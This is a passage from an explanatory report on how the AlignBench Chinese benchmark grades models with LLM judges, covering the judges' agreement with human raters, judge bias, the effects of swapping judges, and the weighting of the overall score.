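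### Why GPT-4 sees one answer at a time

AlignBench uses pointwise grading mainly because it needs far fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models and avoids position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence from MT-Bench that pointwise grades match human judgments about as well as pairwise comparisons do.

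On the opening questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when it compared two answers (pairwise comparison) and 60% of the time when it scored each answer separately (pointwise grading), with ties included. When they counted only cases where both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, agreement was 85% for both methods. GPT-4 gave more ties under pointwise grading, so that method seems to lose some of the finer differences.

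Later research is mixed. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when a model adds superficial features that judges like, the preference reverses in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparison but only 9% with pointwise scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, says pairwise comparison agrees better with people because each answer gives the judge something to measure the other against. It also notes that answers designed to trick a judge fool pointwise graders more easily. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias even in judges that score with written criteria.

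In AlignBench, GPT-4 scores one model's answer at a time, but the prompt always includes a reference answer to the same question. This partly makes up for the lack of a direct comparison between models. In practice, the method is close to comparing every model with the same reference, so it depends heavily on how good the reference answers are.

### Why the analysis comes before the score

A language model writes text in order, so it can base its score on its analysis only if the analysis comes first. Otherwise, it could only use the analysis to justify a score it had already given. Liu and colleagues expect that putting the analysis first will make scores more reliable and easier to interpret.

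The evidence cited is a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten mathematics questions, once in each order. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It made this mistake in 6 trials when it had to solve the problem itself before judging, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

AlignBench's judge criticises the answer but does not have to solve the problem first, so the experiment supports using a reference more directly than it supports AlignBench's kind of written analysis. Even when GPT-4 solved the problem first, it often repeated the mistakes in the answers it was judging.

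### Five score bands and a reference worth 8

The rule calibration divides the scale into five bands.

| Overall score | What the answer must be like |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Irrelevant, seriously wrong or harmful |
| 3–4 | Free of serious errors and mostly harmless, but poor and not what the user needed |
| 5–6 | Broadly what the user needed, but weak on some dimensions |
| 7–8 | About as good as the reference, and good on every dimension |
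| 9–10 | Much better than the reference, with every need met and nearly full marks on every dimension |

The prompt presents the reference answer as an example of an answer worth 8. This gives GPT-4 a fixed point on the scale and leaves room above it for better answers.

Liu and colleagues wrote the rules to guide GPT-4's comparison with the reference and to reduce variation in its scores. They also compared how often human raters and GPT-4 gave each score. GPT-4 gave far fewer 9s and 10s with the rules than with the adapted MT-Bench prompt, which brought it closer to the human raters, who were stricter. If most good answers get 9 or 10, the benchmark can't distinguish the best models from one another.

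A judge model can score as strictly as people do without ranking the answers the same way. If GPT-4 took a point off every score, it would look stricter, but its ranking of the answers would not change.

The top band also means different things in different categories. A letter can be much better than the reference letter, but a correct mathematics solution can hardly be much better than a correct reference solution. A judge that applied the rules literally would almost never give more than 8 in Mathematics. This may partly explain why even the top model in the first ranking averaged 7.80 in Mathematics, against 8.67 in Writing Ability, although it also got some problems wrong.

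### How the scores compared with human ratings

To check the method, Liu and colleagues selected 400 AlignBench questions, taking extra ones from the smaller categories. Eight models produced 3,200 answers in total: GPT-4, three versions of ChatGLM, SparkDesk, a Qwen model with web search, InternLM-7B-Chat and Chinese-Llama2-7B-Chat. Human annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, a coarser scale than GPT-4's because people find fine distinctions hard to make.

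GPT-4 graded the same answers with three prompts. One was the MT-Bench prompt, translated into Chinese and slightly changed. A rules-only prompt added the five bands and the reference score of 8. The full prompt had the rules and the separate dimensions.

| Prompt | Sample-level correlation | System-level correlation | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted MT-Bench | 0.618 | 0.998 | 75.1% |
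| Rules only | 0.628 | 0.999 | 72.4% |
| Full | 0.638 | 0.998 | 75.3% |

The full prompt narrowly came first on two of the measures. Eight answers to each of 400 questions make 11,200 pairs. The human ratings use only five scores, so at least three pairs per question must be tied. That leaves at most 10,000 untied pairs, so a gain of 0.2 percentage points is about 20 pairs at most. The gain in sample-level correlation, 0.020, is also small, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much of it could be due to chance.

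The rules alone lowered pairwise agreement from 75.1% to 72.4%. The bands may have led GPT-4 to give the same score to answers that people distinguished between. Adding the dimensions returned agreement to about its original level. All three prompts used pointwise grading, included a reference answer and asked for an explanation before the score, so the experiment does not show whether those choices helped.

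Because the eight models differed so widely, even a badly flawed judge could reach a system-level correlation of 0.998. Suppose people gave one strong model an average of 4.5, two weak ones 2.2 and 2.0, and five middling ones 3.24, 3.22, 3.20, 3.18 and 3.16. A judge could agree with people on the strong and weak models, put the five middling ones in reverse order, and still score 0.998. The correlation therefore gives a developer little reason to trust the judge on whether a new version is slightly better than the last.

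The human ratings also don't purely measure preference, because the annotators saw the reference answers and were told to rate according to them. In the puzzle about yesterday and tomorrow, an annotator given the reference "Wednesday" might well mark "Sunday" wrong, just as GPT-4 might. In a writing task, the reference could lead both to favour the kind of letter that GPT-4 originally drafted. Without the shared reference, human raters might have agreed with GPT-4 less.

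In an early version of the paper, Liu and colleagues say they excluded ties, where human annotators had scored answers equally, because GPT-4 often detected small differences that the annotators had missed. That may be true, but GPT-4 could also have been separating answers that people really found equally good.

Liu and colleagues think there is plenty of room to improve on 0.638, but they don't report how often two annotators agreed with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 0.638 is already close to the best any judge could achieve.

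### Whether the explanations were any good

A developer may care as much about GPT-4's explanation as about its score, since the explanation could show what to fix. Liu and colleagues therefore took 500 answers, generated an explanation for each with all three prompts, and asked people to compare the explanations in pairs. The raters looked for sound reasoning, clear and detailed writing, and a score that matched the explanation.

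Excluding ties, people preferred the full prompt's explanations to the adapted MT-Bench prompt's in 58.3% of comparisons, and to the rules-only prompt's in 63.4%. The full prompt's advantage was clearer here than in the scores. With ties included, though, it won slightly less than half of the reported comparisons with the adapted MT-Bench prompt (217 of 466). The paper doesn't explain why it reports 466 of these comparisons when there should have been 500.

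The raters' guidelines also favored the full prompt, because they rewarded detail and this prompt makes GPT-4 comment on every dimension. A better explanation does not guarantee a better score. People preferred the rules-only prompt's explanations to those from the adapted MT-Bench prompt 55.9% of the time, even though the rules-only prompt's scores matched people's ordering of answer pairs less often.

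### Weaker agreement on writing and advice

The overall figures hide large differences between categories.

| Category | Sample-level correlation, adapted MT-Bench prompt | Sample-level correlation, full prompt | Pairwise agreement, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Knowledge | 0.738 | 0.739 | 80.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.669 | 0.677 | 77.3% |
| Task-oriented Role Play | 0.621 | 0.653 | 75.9% |
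| Advanced Chinese Understanding | 0.576 | 0.634 | 81.7% |
| Logical Reasoning | 0.600 | 0.622 | 79.1% |
| Fundamental Language Ability | 0.549 | 0.589 | 70.1% |
| Writing Ability | 0.548 | 0.544 | 69.7% |
| Open-ended Questions | 0.524 | 0.539 | 67.9% |

GPT-4 agreed with people least on Open-ended Questions and Writing Ability, where preference matters most. When people preferred one piece of advice or opinion to another, GPT-4 failed to match their order nearly a third of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. In Professional Knowledge, both GPT-4 and the annotators could check facts against the reference. Writing and advice questions have many good answers, and people probably disagree more among themselves about them, which may explain part of the lower agreement.

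Small differences in this table mean little. AlignBench has only 38 Open-ended Questions, for example, so the rise from 0.524 to 0.539 could easily be chance. The low agreement in both categories is more convincing because it appeared with all three prompts.

In Writing Ability, the full prompt did slightly worse than the adapted MT-Bench prompt, with pairwise agreement of 69.7% against 71.4%, even though separate dimensions should have helped most there by having GPT-4 consider creativity. The rules-only prompt did worst, at 65.1%. The rules may lower agreement because they tie the score to a comparison with the reference, and a good letter can be very different from the reference letter. Adding the dimensions seems to have recovered most of the lost agreement.

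The full prompt's largest gain was in Advanced Chinese Understanding, where sample-level correlation rose from 0.576 to 0.634. The rules-only prompt did better there, at 0.667. These questions mostly have checkable answers, so it makes sense that closer comparison with a reference would help.

With the full prompt, Advanced Chinese Understanding also had the highest pairwise agreement of any category but the lowest system-level correlation, at 0.869. This is probably because the models' scores in this category were close together. In the first ranking, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, SparkDesk and the two larger ChatGLM models all scored between 6.76 and 7.17, so small errors in judging could easily change their order. As a judge, GPT-4 was fairly good at telling which of two answers about Chinese language or culture people would rate higher, but a narrow lead in this category is weak evidence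 that one model is better than another.

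## What changes when the judge changes

ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from Zhipu AI, has very different AlignBench scores from two judges. Liu and colleagues reported 4.97 out of 10 with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. *COIG-P* (2025), a paper presenting a large set of Chinese preference data, reports 3.46 with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 1.51-point difference is larger than the gap between ChatGLM3-6B and Zhipu's ChatGLM-turbo in Liu and colleagues' ranking.

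So an AlignBench score belongs to the questions and the judge together, and a number quoted without its judge is hard to interpret.

### Where the missing point and a half went

Besides the judge, two other things may have changed. Version 1.1 of AlignBench corrected some reference answers, and *COIG-P* reran the models, so GPT-4o graded new answers. The scores by category give some clues about which change mattered most.

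| Category | Liu and colleagues, judged by GPT-4 | *COIG-P*, judged by GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Ability | 6.83 | 3.75 | −3.08 |
| Advanced Chinese Understanding | 5.29 | 2.86 | −2.43 |
| Professional Knowledge | 5.73 | 3.54 | −2.19 |
| Open-ended Questions | 6.71 | 4.63 | −2.08 |
| Task-oriented Role Play | 6.28 | 4.20 | −2.08 |
| Fundamental Language Ability | 5.75 | 3.81 | −1.94 |
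| Logical Reasoning | 4.14 | 3.25 | −0.89 |
| Mathematics | 3.55 | 3.00 | −0.55 |

Corrected references are unlikely to explain much of the drop. They should matter most for questions with right or wrong answers, but the biggest drop is in Writing Ability, where a reference answer such as a letter contains few facts to correct.

Random variation in the new answers can't explain the difference alone either. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 1.5, chance would rarely move the average of 75 writing questions by more than half a point. A different set-up could lower the average more, for example if a tight length limit cut off letters and stories in the middle.

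The judge is the most likely main cause, because GPT-4o seems to have graded all the models harshly. The top score in *COIG-P* is 6.93, which GPT-4o gave to itself. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 7.53 in the first ranking, and the newer model seems unlikely to be worse at answering people in Chinese. ChatGLM3-6B's mathematics score probably fell less because it was already near the bottom of the scale.

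A tester could measure each cause separately by changing one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues published the models' original answers, so GPT-4o could regrade them with the original references. Any change in the scores would then come from the judge. Regrading the same answers with the corrected references would show the effect of the corrections, and grading new answers would show the rest of the change. Each step needs only 683 grades per model.

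### When the order changes too

A new judge can change the order of models as well as lower their scores. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports AlignBench scores of 6.65 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 6.46 for InternLM3-8B-Instruct, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *COIG-P* reports 5.90 and 6.00, which puts InternLM3 ahead. Both margins are close to what chance could produce, so it would be risky to choose a model based on either.

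A fair comparison has to keep several things the same:

- the version of the questions and reference answers
- the exact version of the judge, its prompt and its settings
- the way the models produce their answers, including temperature, length limit and whether they reason first
- the formula that combines the scores

OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, so "judged by GPT-4o" does not fully identify the judge. The safest approach is to rerun every model with one judge, as *COIG-P* did.

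### CritiqueLLM and the meaning of 95%

When the judge is a company's paid model, the costs add up and the company can change or withdraw it. Several groups have therefore trained their own judges. The earliest for AlignBench was CritiqueLLM (2023), by Ke, Wen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the benchmark. They had GPT-4 write critiques and scores for models' answers, then trained their model to produce similar ones. This makes judging cheaper, but the new judge can learn GPT-4's mistakes and biases.

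An early version of the AlignBench paper said that CritiqueLLM recovered 95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability. That percentage depends on the measure used, and it does not mean that the two judges agree on 95% of answers. For example, 95% of GPT-4's sample-level correlation with human judgments (0.638) would be about 0.61.

*52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a report on a series of Chinese models, gives CritiqueLLM's scores for three models from the first ranking. The report says the benchmark comes with models' responses, so both judges probably graded the same answers.

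| Model | Overall, GPT-4 as judge | Overall, CritiqueLLM as judge | Six language categories, GPT-4 | Six language categories, CritiqueLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.01 | 7.58 | 8.29 | 8.05 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 7.53 | 6.83 | 7.59 | 7.26 |
| ChatGLM-turbo | 6.24 | 6.36 | 7.49 | 7.73 |

The overall order stays the same, but ChatGLM-turbo's gap to the June version of GPT-4 shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.47. In the language categories, ChatGLM-turbo moves from slightly behind to well ahead. A company choosing an assistant for writing Chinese letters could reasonably have picked either model, depending on which judge it trusted.

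### How CompassJudger-1 learned to judge

CritiqueLLM was used mainly for AlignBench. Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) designed CompassJudger-1 as a single downloadable judge for many benchmarks, each with its own prompt and output format. They trained it in four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

The roughly 900,000 training examples came from public judging data, the team's own evaluations, general instructions, and reward data, which mostly records the winner of a pair without an explanation. Many of the public judgments came from older models such as ChatGPT, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B judge those cases again. The team also balanced the question types.

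Reward data is plentiful, but training on too much of it made the judge worse. When its share of the training data rose from 66% to 83%, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench, an English test of picking the better answer, only went from 83.1% to 83.4%. Its score on JudgerBench, a test built by Cao and colleagues, fell from 69.7% to 43.8%. The model had learned to give bare verdicts and could no longer write the critiques that many benchmarks require. They settled on a share between 50% and 70%.

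Datasets containing any Chinese made up less than 8% of the pool from which the team drew its judging and reward examples, and about half of that was mathematics. The final mix may have had a larger share of Chinese data, but probably little of it covered everyday social situations, such as politely declining a relative's invitation.

### Testing judges in Chinese and English

JudgerBench has two parts with different answer keys. Part A has about 1,500 pairs of answers, half in Chinese and half in English, and the judge has to pick the one a person voted for on a public comparison site. Part A deliberately includes cases where people preferred the shorter answer. Part B takes 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, including AlignBench, and checks whether the judge's verdicts match GPT-4o's.

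| Judge | Matches people, English | Matches people, Chinese | Matches GPT-4o, AlignBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 60.8% | Sets the key |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.5% | 59.0% | 87.8% |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 61.4% | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| CompassJudger-1 14B | 59.9% | 61.5% | 83.9% |
| CompassJudger-1 7B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 53.5% | 77.7% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in Part A, so none of these judges is good at predicting a single Chinese user's vote. With about 750 pairs per language, each figure could be off by 3 or 4 points, so the top few judges in Chinese are effectively tied. GPT-4o does worse in Chinese than in English, but the two halves have different questions and voters, so language may not be the reason.

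GPT-4o automatically gets full marks in Part B of JudgerBench because its own verdicts are the answer key. This inflates its overall score, which is 81.8% against 72.7% for the largest CompassJudger-1. On human votes alone, averaged over the two languages, its lead is only about 2 points.

Cao and colleagues also use Part B to claim that their CompassJudger-1 judges reach over 95% of GPT-4o's judging ability. This figure refers to the correlation between the average scores that the judges and GPT-4o give to models. The 32-billion-parameter judge has a correlation of 0.963, but it gives the same verdict as GPT-4o on only 72.0% of individual comparisons across the four benchmarks. On the AlignBench questions, Qwen2.5-72B, which was not trained as a judge, matches GPT-4o slightly more often than any version of CompassJudger-1.

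Cao and colleagues considered AlignBench's reference answers outdated, so they left them out of this test and had the judges compare pairs of answers instead. Part B therefore provides little evidence of how well a new judge would do AlignBench's usual grading.

The results by subject vary much more than the averages.

| Subject | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | CompassJudger-1 32B, English | CompassJudger-1 32B, Chinese |
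|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain teasers | 82% | 77% | 66% | 69% |
| Mathematics | 83% | 67% | 78% | 71% |
| Reasoning | 67% | 66% | 58% | 53% |
| Creative tasks | 67% | 63% | 55% | 60% |
| Science | 64% | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Code | 73% | 58% | 75% | 61% |
| Humanities | 55% | 58% | 49% | 69% |
| AI | 53% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| Chat | 61% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| Role play | 62% | 51% | 56% | 53% |

In Chinese chat and role play, both judges do little better than guessing. These are ordinary uses of an assistant, and probably the ones where people's tastes differ most. Cao and colleagues write that GPT-4o leads in every subject, but in Chinese it trails CompassJudger-1 in mathematics and humanities. If the pairs are spread evenly across subjects, each figure is based on about 75 pairs and could be off by around 11 points, so only the large differences are worth considering.

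### Training on verdicts with known answers

To train CompassJudger-2, Zhang and colleagues started with cases already labeled with the right verdict. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote eight judgments of each case, covering what the user wanted and the strengths and weaknesses of each answer before giving a verdict. The team threw away judgments with the wrong verdict and trained the new judge on the rest.

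They also added a penalty at the exact point where the judge writes its verdict:

max(0, 10 − log p(correct) + log p(wrong)),

where p is the probability the judge gives to each verdict. The penalty disappears only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. This makes sense for a mathematics problem. It fits two good wedding messages less well, because people might split 55 to 45 between them and a judge trained this way would still learn to sound certain.

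The penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average over four tests from 69.9 to 72.1. About two thirds of the gain came from one test, RMB. On JudgerBenchV2, the test with Chinese questions from real users, the score rose only from 60.2 to 60.5.

JudgerBenchV2 has 100 questions in each of ten areas. Ten models answer each question, and the judge compares every answer with one from GPT-4o-mini. The final score combines the judge's accuracy on these pairs with how well it reproduces the ranking of the models. The 32-billion-parameter version of CompassJudger-2 scored 62.2, slightly below the 63.0 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size.

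The answer key here is the majority verdict of three models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, rather than of people. The last two are also among the judges tested, which gives them an advantage because their own votes count toward the majority. Even if three judges each chose at random between two verdicts, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 came first with 64.4.

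The critiques seem somewhat useful. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its AlignBench answers after reading CompassJudger-2's comments, its score rose from 4.90 to 5.20. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 0.11 with CompassJudger-2's comments but lost 0.22 with those from a rival judge, RISE, so bad criticism can make answers worse.

### Position and length

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each opening question in MT-Bench and showing them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Otherwise, it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. An early version of Claude was consistent only 24% of the time. These pairs were unusually close, so position should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

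"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for length bias by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists, each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. GPT-4 was good at spotting repetition, but this doesn't show that it could resist padding that adds relevant but unnecessary detail, which is much more common in real answers.

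The judge's prompt can also reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added a note that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct. The accuracy of RISE's 32-billion-parameter version then fell by 10.7% on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, while CompassJudger-2 was less sensitive to the change. AlignBench's richness criterion could have a similar effect in writing tasks.

### Does GPT-4 favour itself?

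Self-preference is harder to measure, since a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with people's and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did. Claude gave itself a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They thought the data were too limited to establish a bias.

AlignBench is especially exposed to self-preference. GPT-4 drafted the reference answers, scored answers for the difficulty filter, and judged the models, and two versions of GPT-4 took the first two places in the ranking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge self-preference as a possible bias, along with position and length, and leave all three to future work.

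CritiqueLLM's scores are the closest thing to an outside check on GPT-4's grades. They are 0.70 lower than GPT-4's for the June version of GPT-4 and 0.12 higher for ChatGLM-turbo. GPT-4 may have favoured its own answers, but CritiqueLLM is hardly neutral either, because some of its authors had ties to Zhipu, which makes ChatGLM.

With CritiqueLLM as the judge, the June version of GPT-4 lost 1.06 points in the two reasoning categories and only 0.33 in the six language ones. A simple bias by GPT-4 towards its own style doesn't seem to explain this, since it should show up most in writing and conversation. CritiqueLLM may just have been worse at recognising correct mathematics. Replacing the judge also leaves GPT-4's drafts in the reference answers, so any advantage from resembling them would remain. Human ratings made without seeing the references would be a better test.

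### The same answers in another language

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested whether a judge's verdict stays the same after translation. The test, called Judge-LS, uses the 419 items of LLMBar, an English benchmark in which one of two answers clearly follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to preserve all mistakes, translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four fairly cheap models judged each version with the two answers in both orders.

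| Judge | Accuracy: English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdict depends on order: English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |

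All four judges were most accurate in English. Changing the language changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts. In Chinese, about 10% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. The order of the answers affected verdicts most in the mixed-language versions, which is a practical concern because many Chinese users leave software terms and product names in English.

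Some of the verdict changes may have nothing to do with Chinese. Rewording an item in English could also change its verdict, and Yin didn't test that. Translation can also fix or introduce mistakes. When Yin left out 19 items that an automatic check had flagged, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed. Bilingual readers didn't fully check the translations.

Yin also had the judges compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored Chinese most, choosing it in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

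Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 11,478 exam questions, professionally translated from English into 14 languages, including Chinese. When the two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the English one, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore language. The preference was clearest when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, only some judges preferred the English answer.

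Differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement. Yin's judges could declare a tie between two equally good answers. Zhou and colleagues required theirs to pick one without giving an explanation, so a judge that didn't know the right answer had to rely on something else, and language was one obvious cue. The two studies also used different models as judges. Neither result establishes what happens in AlignBench, where the question, the answer and the reference are normally all in Chinese.

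Zhou and colleagues found that when both answers were in the same language, judges did best in European languages, then Asian ones including Chinese, then African ones. The gap with English was smallest in mathematics and engineering, and larger in subjects such as psychology and business. This is worrying for preference benchmarks, since judging a wedding message, for example, draws more on social knowledge than on mathematics.

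They also tested whether judges gave text lower scores simply because it was unfamiliar, measured by how low a probability the judge model assigned to the wording. Unfamiliarity explained part of the bias. For the judge they describe in most detail, the language itself added much less to the explanation for Chinese than for Yoruba, which suggests that the bias affects Chinese less than languages with little training data.

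The problem extends beyond these two studies. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages and found that agreement between languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That average includes languages in which models are much weaker than in Chinese.

### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

Position bias lets an answer win because of where it appears. The standard remedy is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and to count a win only if both verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments and turns many comparisons into ties, about 15% on average in Yin's Chinese test. Swapping doesn't correct biases related to length, self-preference or language, because a judge that prefers long answers, for example, will prefer them in both orders. AlignBench's pointwise grading scores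 each answer separately, so it doesn't need swapping.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 75%. Judges trained on similar data, or on each other's verdicts, are likely to share many of their mistakes. For example, if all three are biased toward long answers, the majority vote will have the same bias.

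*COIG-P* used eight models to score the answers in its training data. Two postgraduate students checked 240 of the resulting pairs and approved 90.8%. That is encouraging, but these pairs were easy to judge because the team had kept only those with a clear difference in score. Panels of model judges remain rare outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and lists only one that combined the verdicts of several judges.

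Reference answers help most with facts and mathematics, provided they are correct and up to date. They help less with letters and advice, where a shared reference can lead every judge on a panel to favour the same way of answering.

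## How the overall score is built and how subsets isolate general alignment

AlignBench's overall score is not a plain average of its 683 grades. It is the average of two sub-scores. The reasoning average is the mean of the Mathematics and Logical Reasoning scores, and the language average is the mean of the other six category scores:

overall = ½ × (sum of the 2 reasoning scores ÷ 2) + ½ × (sum of the 6 other scores ÷ 6).

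This formula reproduces all 17 overall scores in Liu and colleagues' ranking to within rounding. ChatGLM-turbo, for example, scored 4.74 in Mathematics and 5.26 in Logical Reasoning, which gives a reasoning average of 5.00. Its other six scores average 7.49, so its overall score is 6.24.

The name "language average" is a little misleading, because it includes Professional Knowledge, where a question may be about physics or law.

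### What each category is worth

Mathematics and Logical Reasoning together make up 204 of the 683 questions (30%) but count for 50% of the score. Each of the other categories counts for one twelfth, regardless of how many questions it has. The last column of the table below compares a single question's weight in this score with its weight in a plain average of all 683.

| Category | Share of questions | Share of overall score | Weight of one question |
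|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Reasoning | 13.5% | 25.0% | 1.86 |
| Mathematics | 16.4% | 25.0% | 1.52 |
| Open-ended Questions | 5.6% | 8.3% | 1.50 |
| Advanced Chinese Understanding | 8.5% | 8.3% | 0.98 |
| Fundamental Language Ability | 10.0% | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| Writing Ability | 11.0% | 8.3% | 0.76 |
| Task-oriented Role Play | 17.0% | 8.3% | 0.49 |
| Professional Knowledge | 18.2% | 8.3% | 0.46 |

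One logic puzzle counts about four times as much toward the overall score as one question on law or chemistry. Raising a model's Mathematics score by one point adds 0.25 to it, while the same improvement in Writing Ability adds 0.08.

Reasoning affects the overall score more than its 50% weight suggests, because models differ more in reasoning than in language. Among the 17 models, reasoning averages ran from 2.47 to 7.73 and language averages from 4.23 to 8.29. Reasoning accounts for nearly all of the 1.29-point lead that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had over ChatGLM-turbo, because their language averages differed by only 0.10.

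The weights can also decide which model ranks higher. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.08 overall, against 5.83 for ChatGLM-pro, another of Zhipu's models, but its language average was lower, at 6.82 against 7.01. With equal weight for all eight categories, the two would have been almost level, at 6.45 and 6.42.

Reversals like this are uncommon in the first ranking. The top four models are in the same order on the language average and the overall score, and most of the others keep their places or move by one. Strong models tended to be better at everything, so the weights affected the gaps between models more than their order. The weights matter most for models of similar quality, and a buyer is likely to be choosing between such models.

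It's hard to say what the right weights are. Giving reasoning half the weight might suit a student who mostly wants help with mathematics, but it seems too much for someone who mostly writes messages and reports. Weighting by the number of questions wouldn't reflect ordinary use either, because the difficulty filter affected those numbers.

### Which categories to keep

A tester could measure general alignment, meaning how well a model serves people on everyday requests, by leaving out some categories. The table gives the results for four models from the first ranking, with the remaining categories weighted equally.

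| Categories kept | Questions | GPT-4 (June 2023) | ChatGLM-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | ChatGLM-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, with AlignBench's own weights | 683 | 7.53 | 6.24 | 6.08 | 5.83 |
| Without the two reasoning categories | 479 | 7.59 | 7.49 | 6.82 | 7.01 |
| Also without Professional Knowledge | 355 | 7.52 | 7.54 | 6.82 | 7.03 |
| Writing Ability, Task-oriented Role Play and Open-ended Questions | 229 | 7.62 | 7.90 | 7.20 | 7.29 |
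| Open-ended Questions only | 38 | 7.42 | 8.16 | 7.29 | 7.47 |

The best argument for keeping all 683 questions is that people want correct answers. Someone who asks how much interest they will pay on a loan is badly served by a friendly, well-organised reply with the wrong figure. Developers who collect preferences usually agree. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Zhipu trained its ChatGLM models, annotators had to count accuracy and logical consistency as part of helpfulness. The students who checked pairs for *COIG-P* had to confirm that the preferred answer was correct as well as preferable. The drawback is that a model's overall score can rise a lot because it got better at calculus, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell why it rose.

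Dropping the reasoning categories leaves 479 questions. This subset is the most convenient because its score is the language average, which many papers already report. It excludes the puzzles and calculations with a single right answer but keeps 124 questions of specialised knowledge, more than a quarter of the subset. Some of those, for instance in physics, probably need calculation too.

Removing Professional Knowledge too leaves 355 questions that are closer to what most people ask an assistant. But the selection is not very consistent. It keeps Advanced Chinese Understanding, although most of its questions have checkable answers, and Fundamental Language Ability, which includes sorting texts into categories. There is a reasonable case for keeping both, since almost any Chinese user benefits from a model that understands idioms and can extract names from a news item, whereas few need one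 that knows organic chemistry.

A stricter subset of 229 questions would keep only writing, role play and requests for advice, where tastes matter most. Keeping only Open-ended Questions would leave 38. Scores on these questions would be less reliable, because the judge agrees with people less often on writing and advice than on factual questions.

Even these categories require reasoning. One example request in Hou and colleagues is for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000. To answer it well, a model has to add up fares, hotel nights and tickets, and fit the sights into three days. An appealing itinerary still fails if it costs 6,000. A model playing an interviewer has to detect when a candidate's answer contradicts an earlier one, and a detective story needs a solution that works.

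A subset can reduce the influence of reasoning but not remove it. A tester could also compare models with similar reasoning scores. In the first ranking, ChatGLM-turbo and Qwen-14B-Chat averaged 5.00 and 4.81 on reasoning, but 7.49 and 6.63 on language. The language gap is harder to explain by general problem-solving ability. WritingPreferenceBench goes further by controlling for correctness within each pair of answers.

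Very few papers seem to score models on only part of AlignBench and explain why, and no standard subset has emerged. Hou and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *COIG-P* all report every category and the overall score. The main results in *TaP* give the two averages and the overall score, while *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives only the overall score. Reporting everything is better because readers can then calculate the score for any subset.

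### Models with very uneven scores

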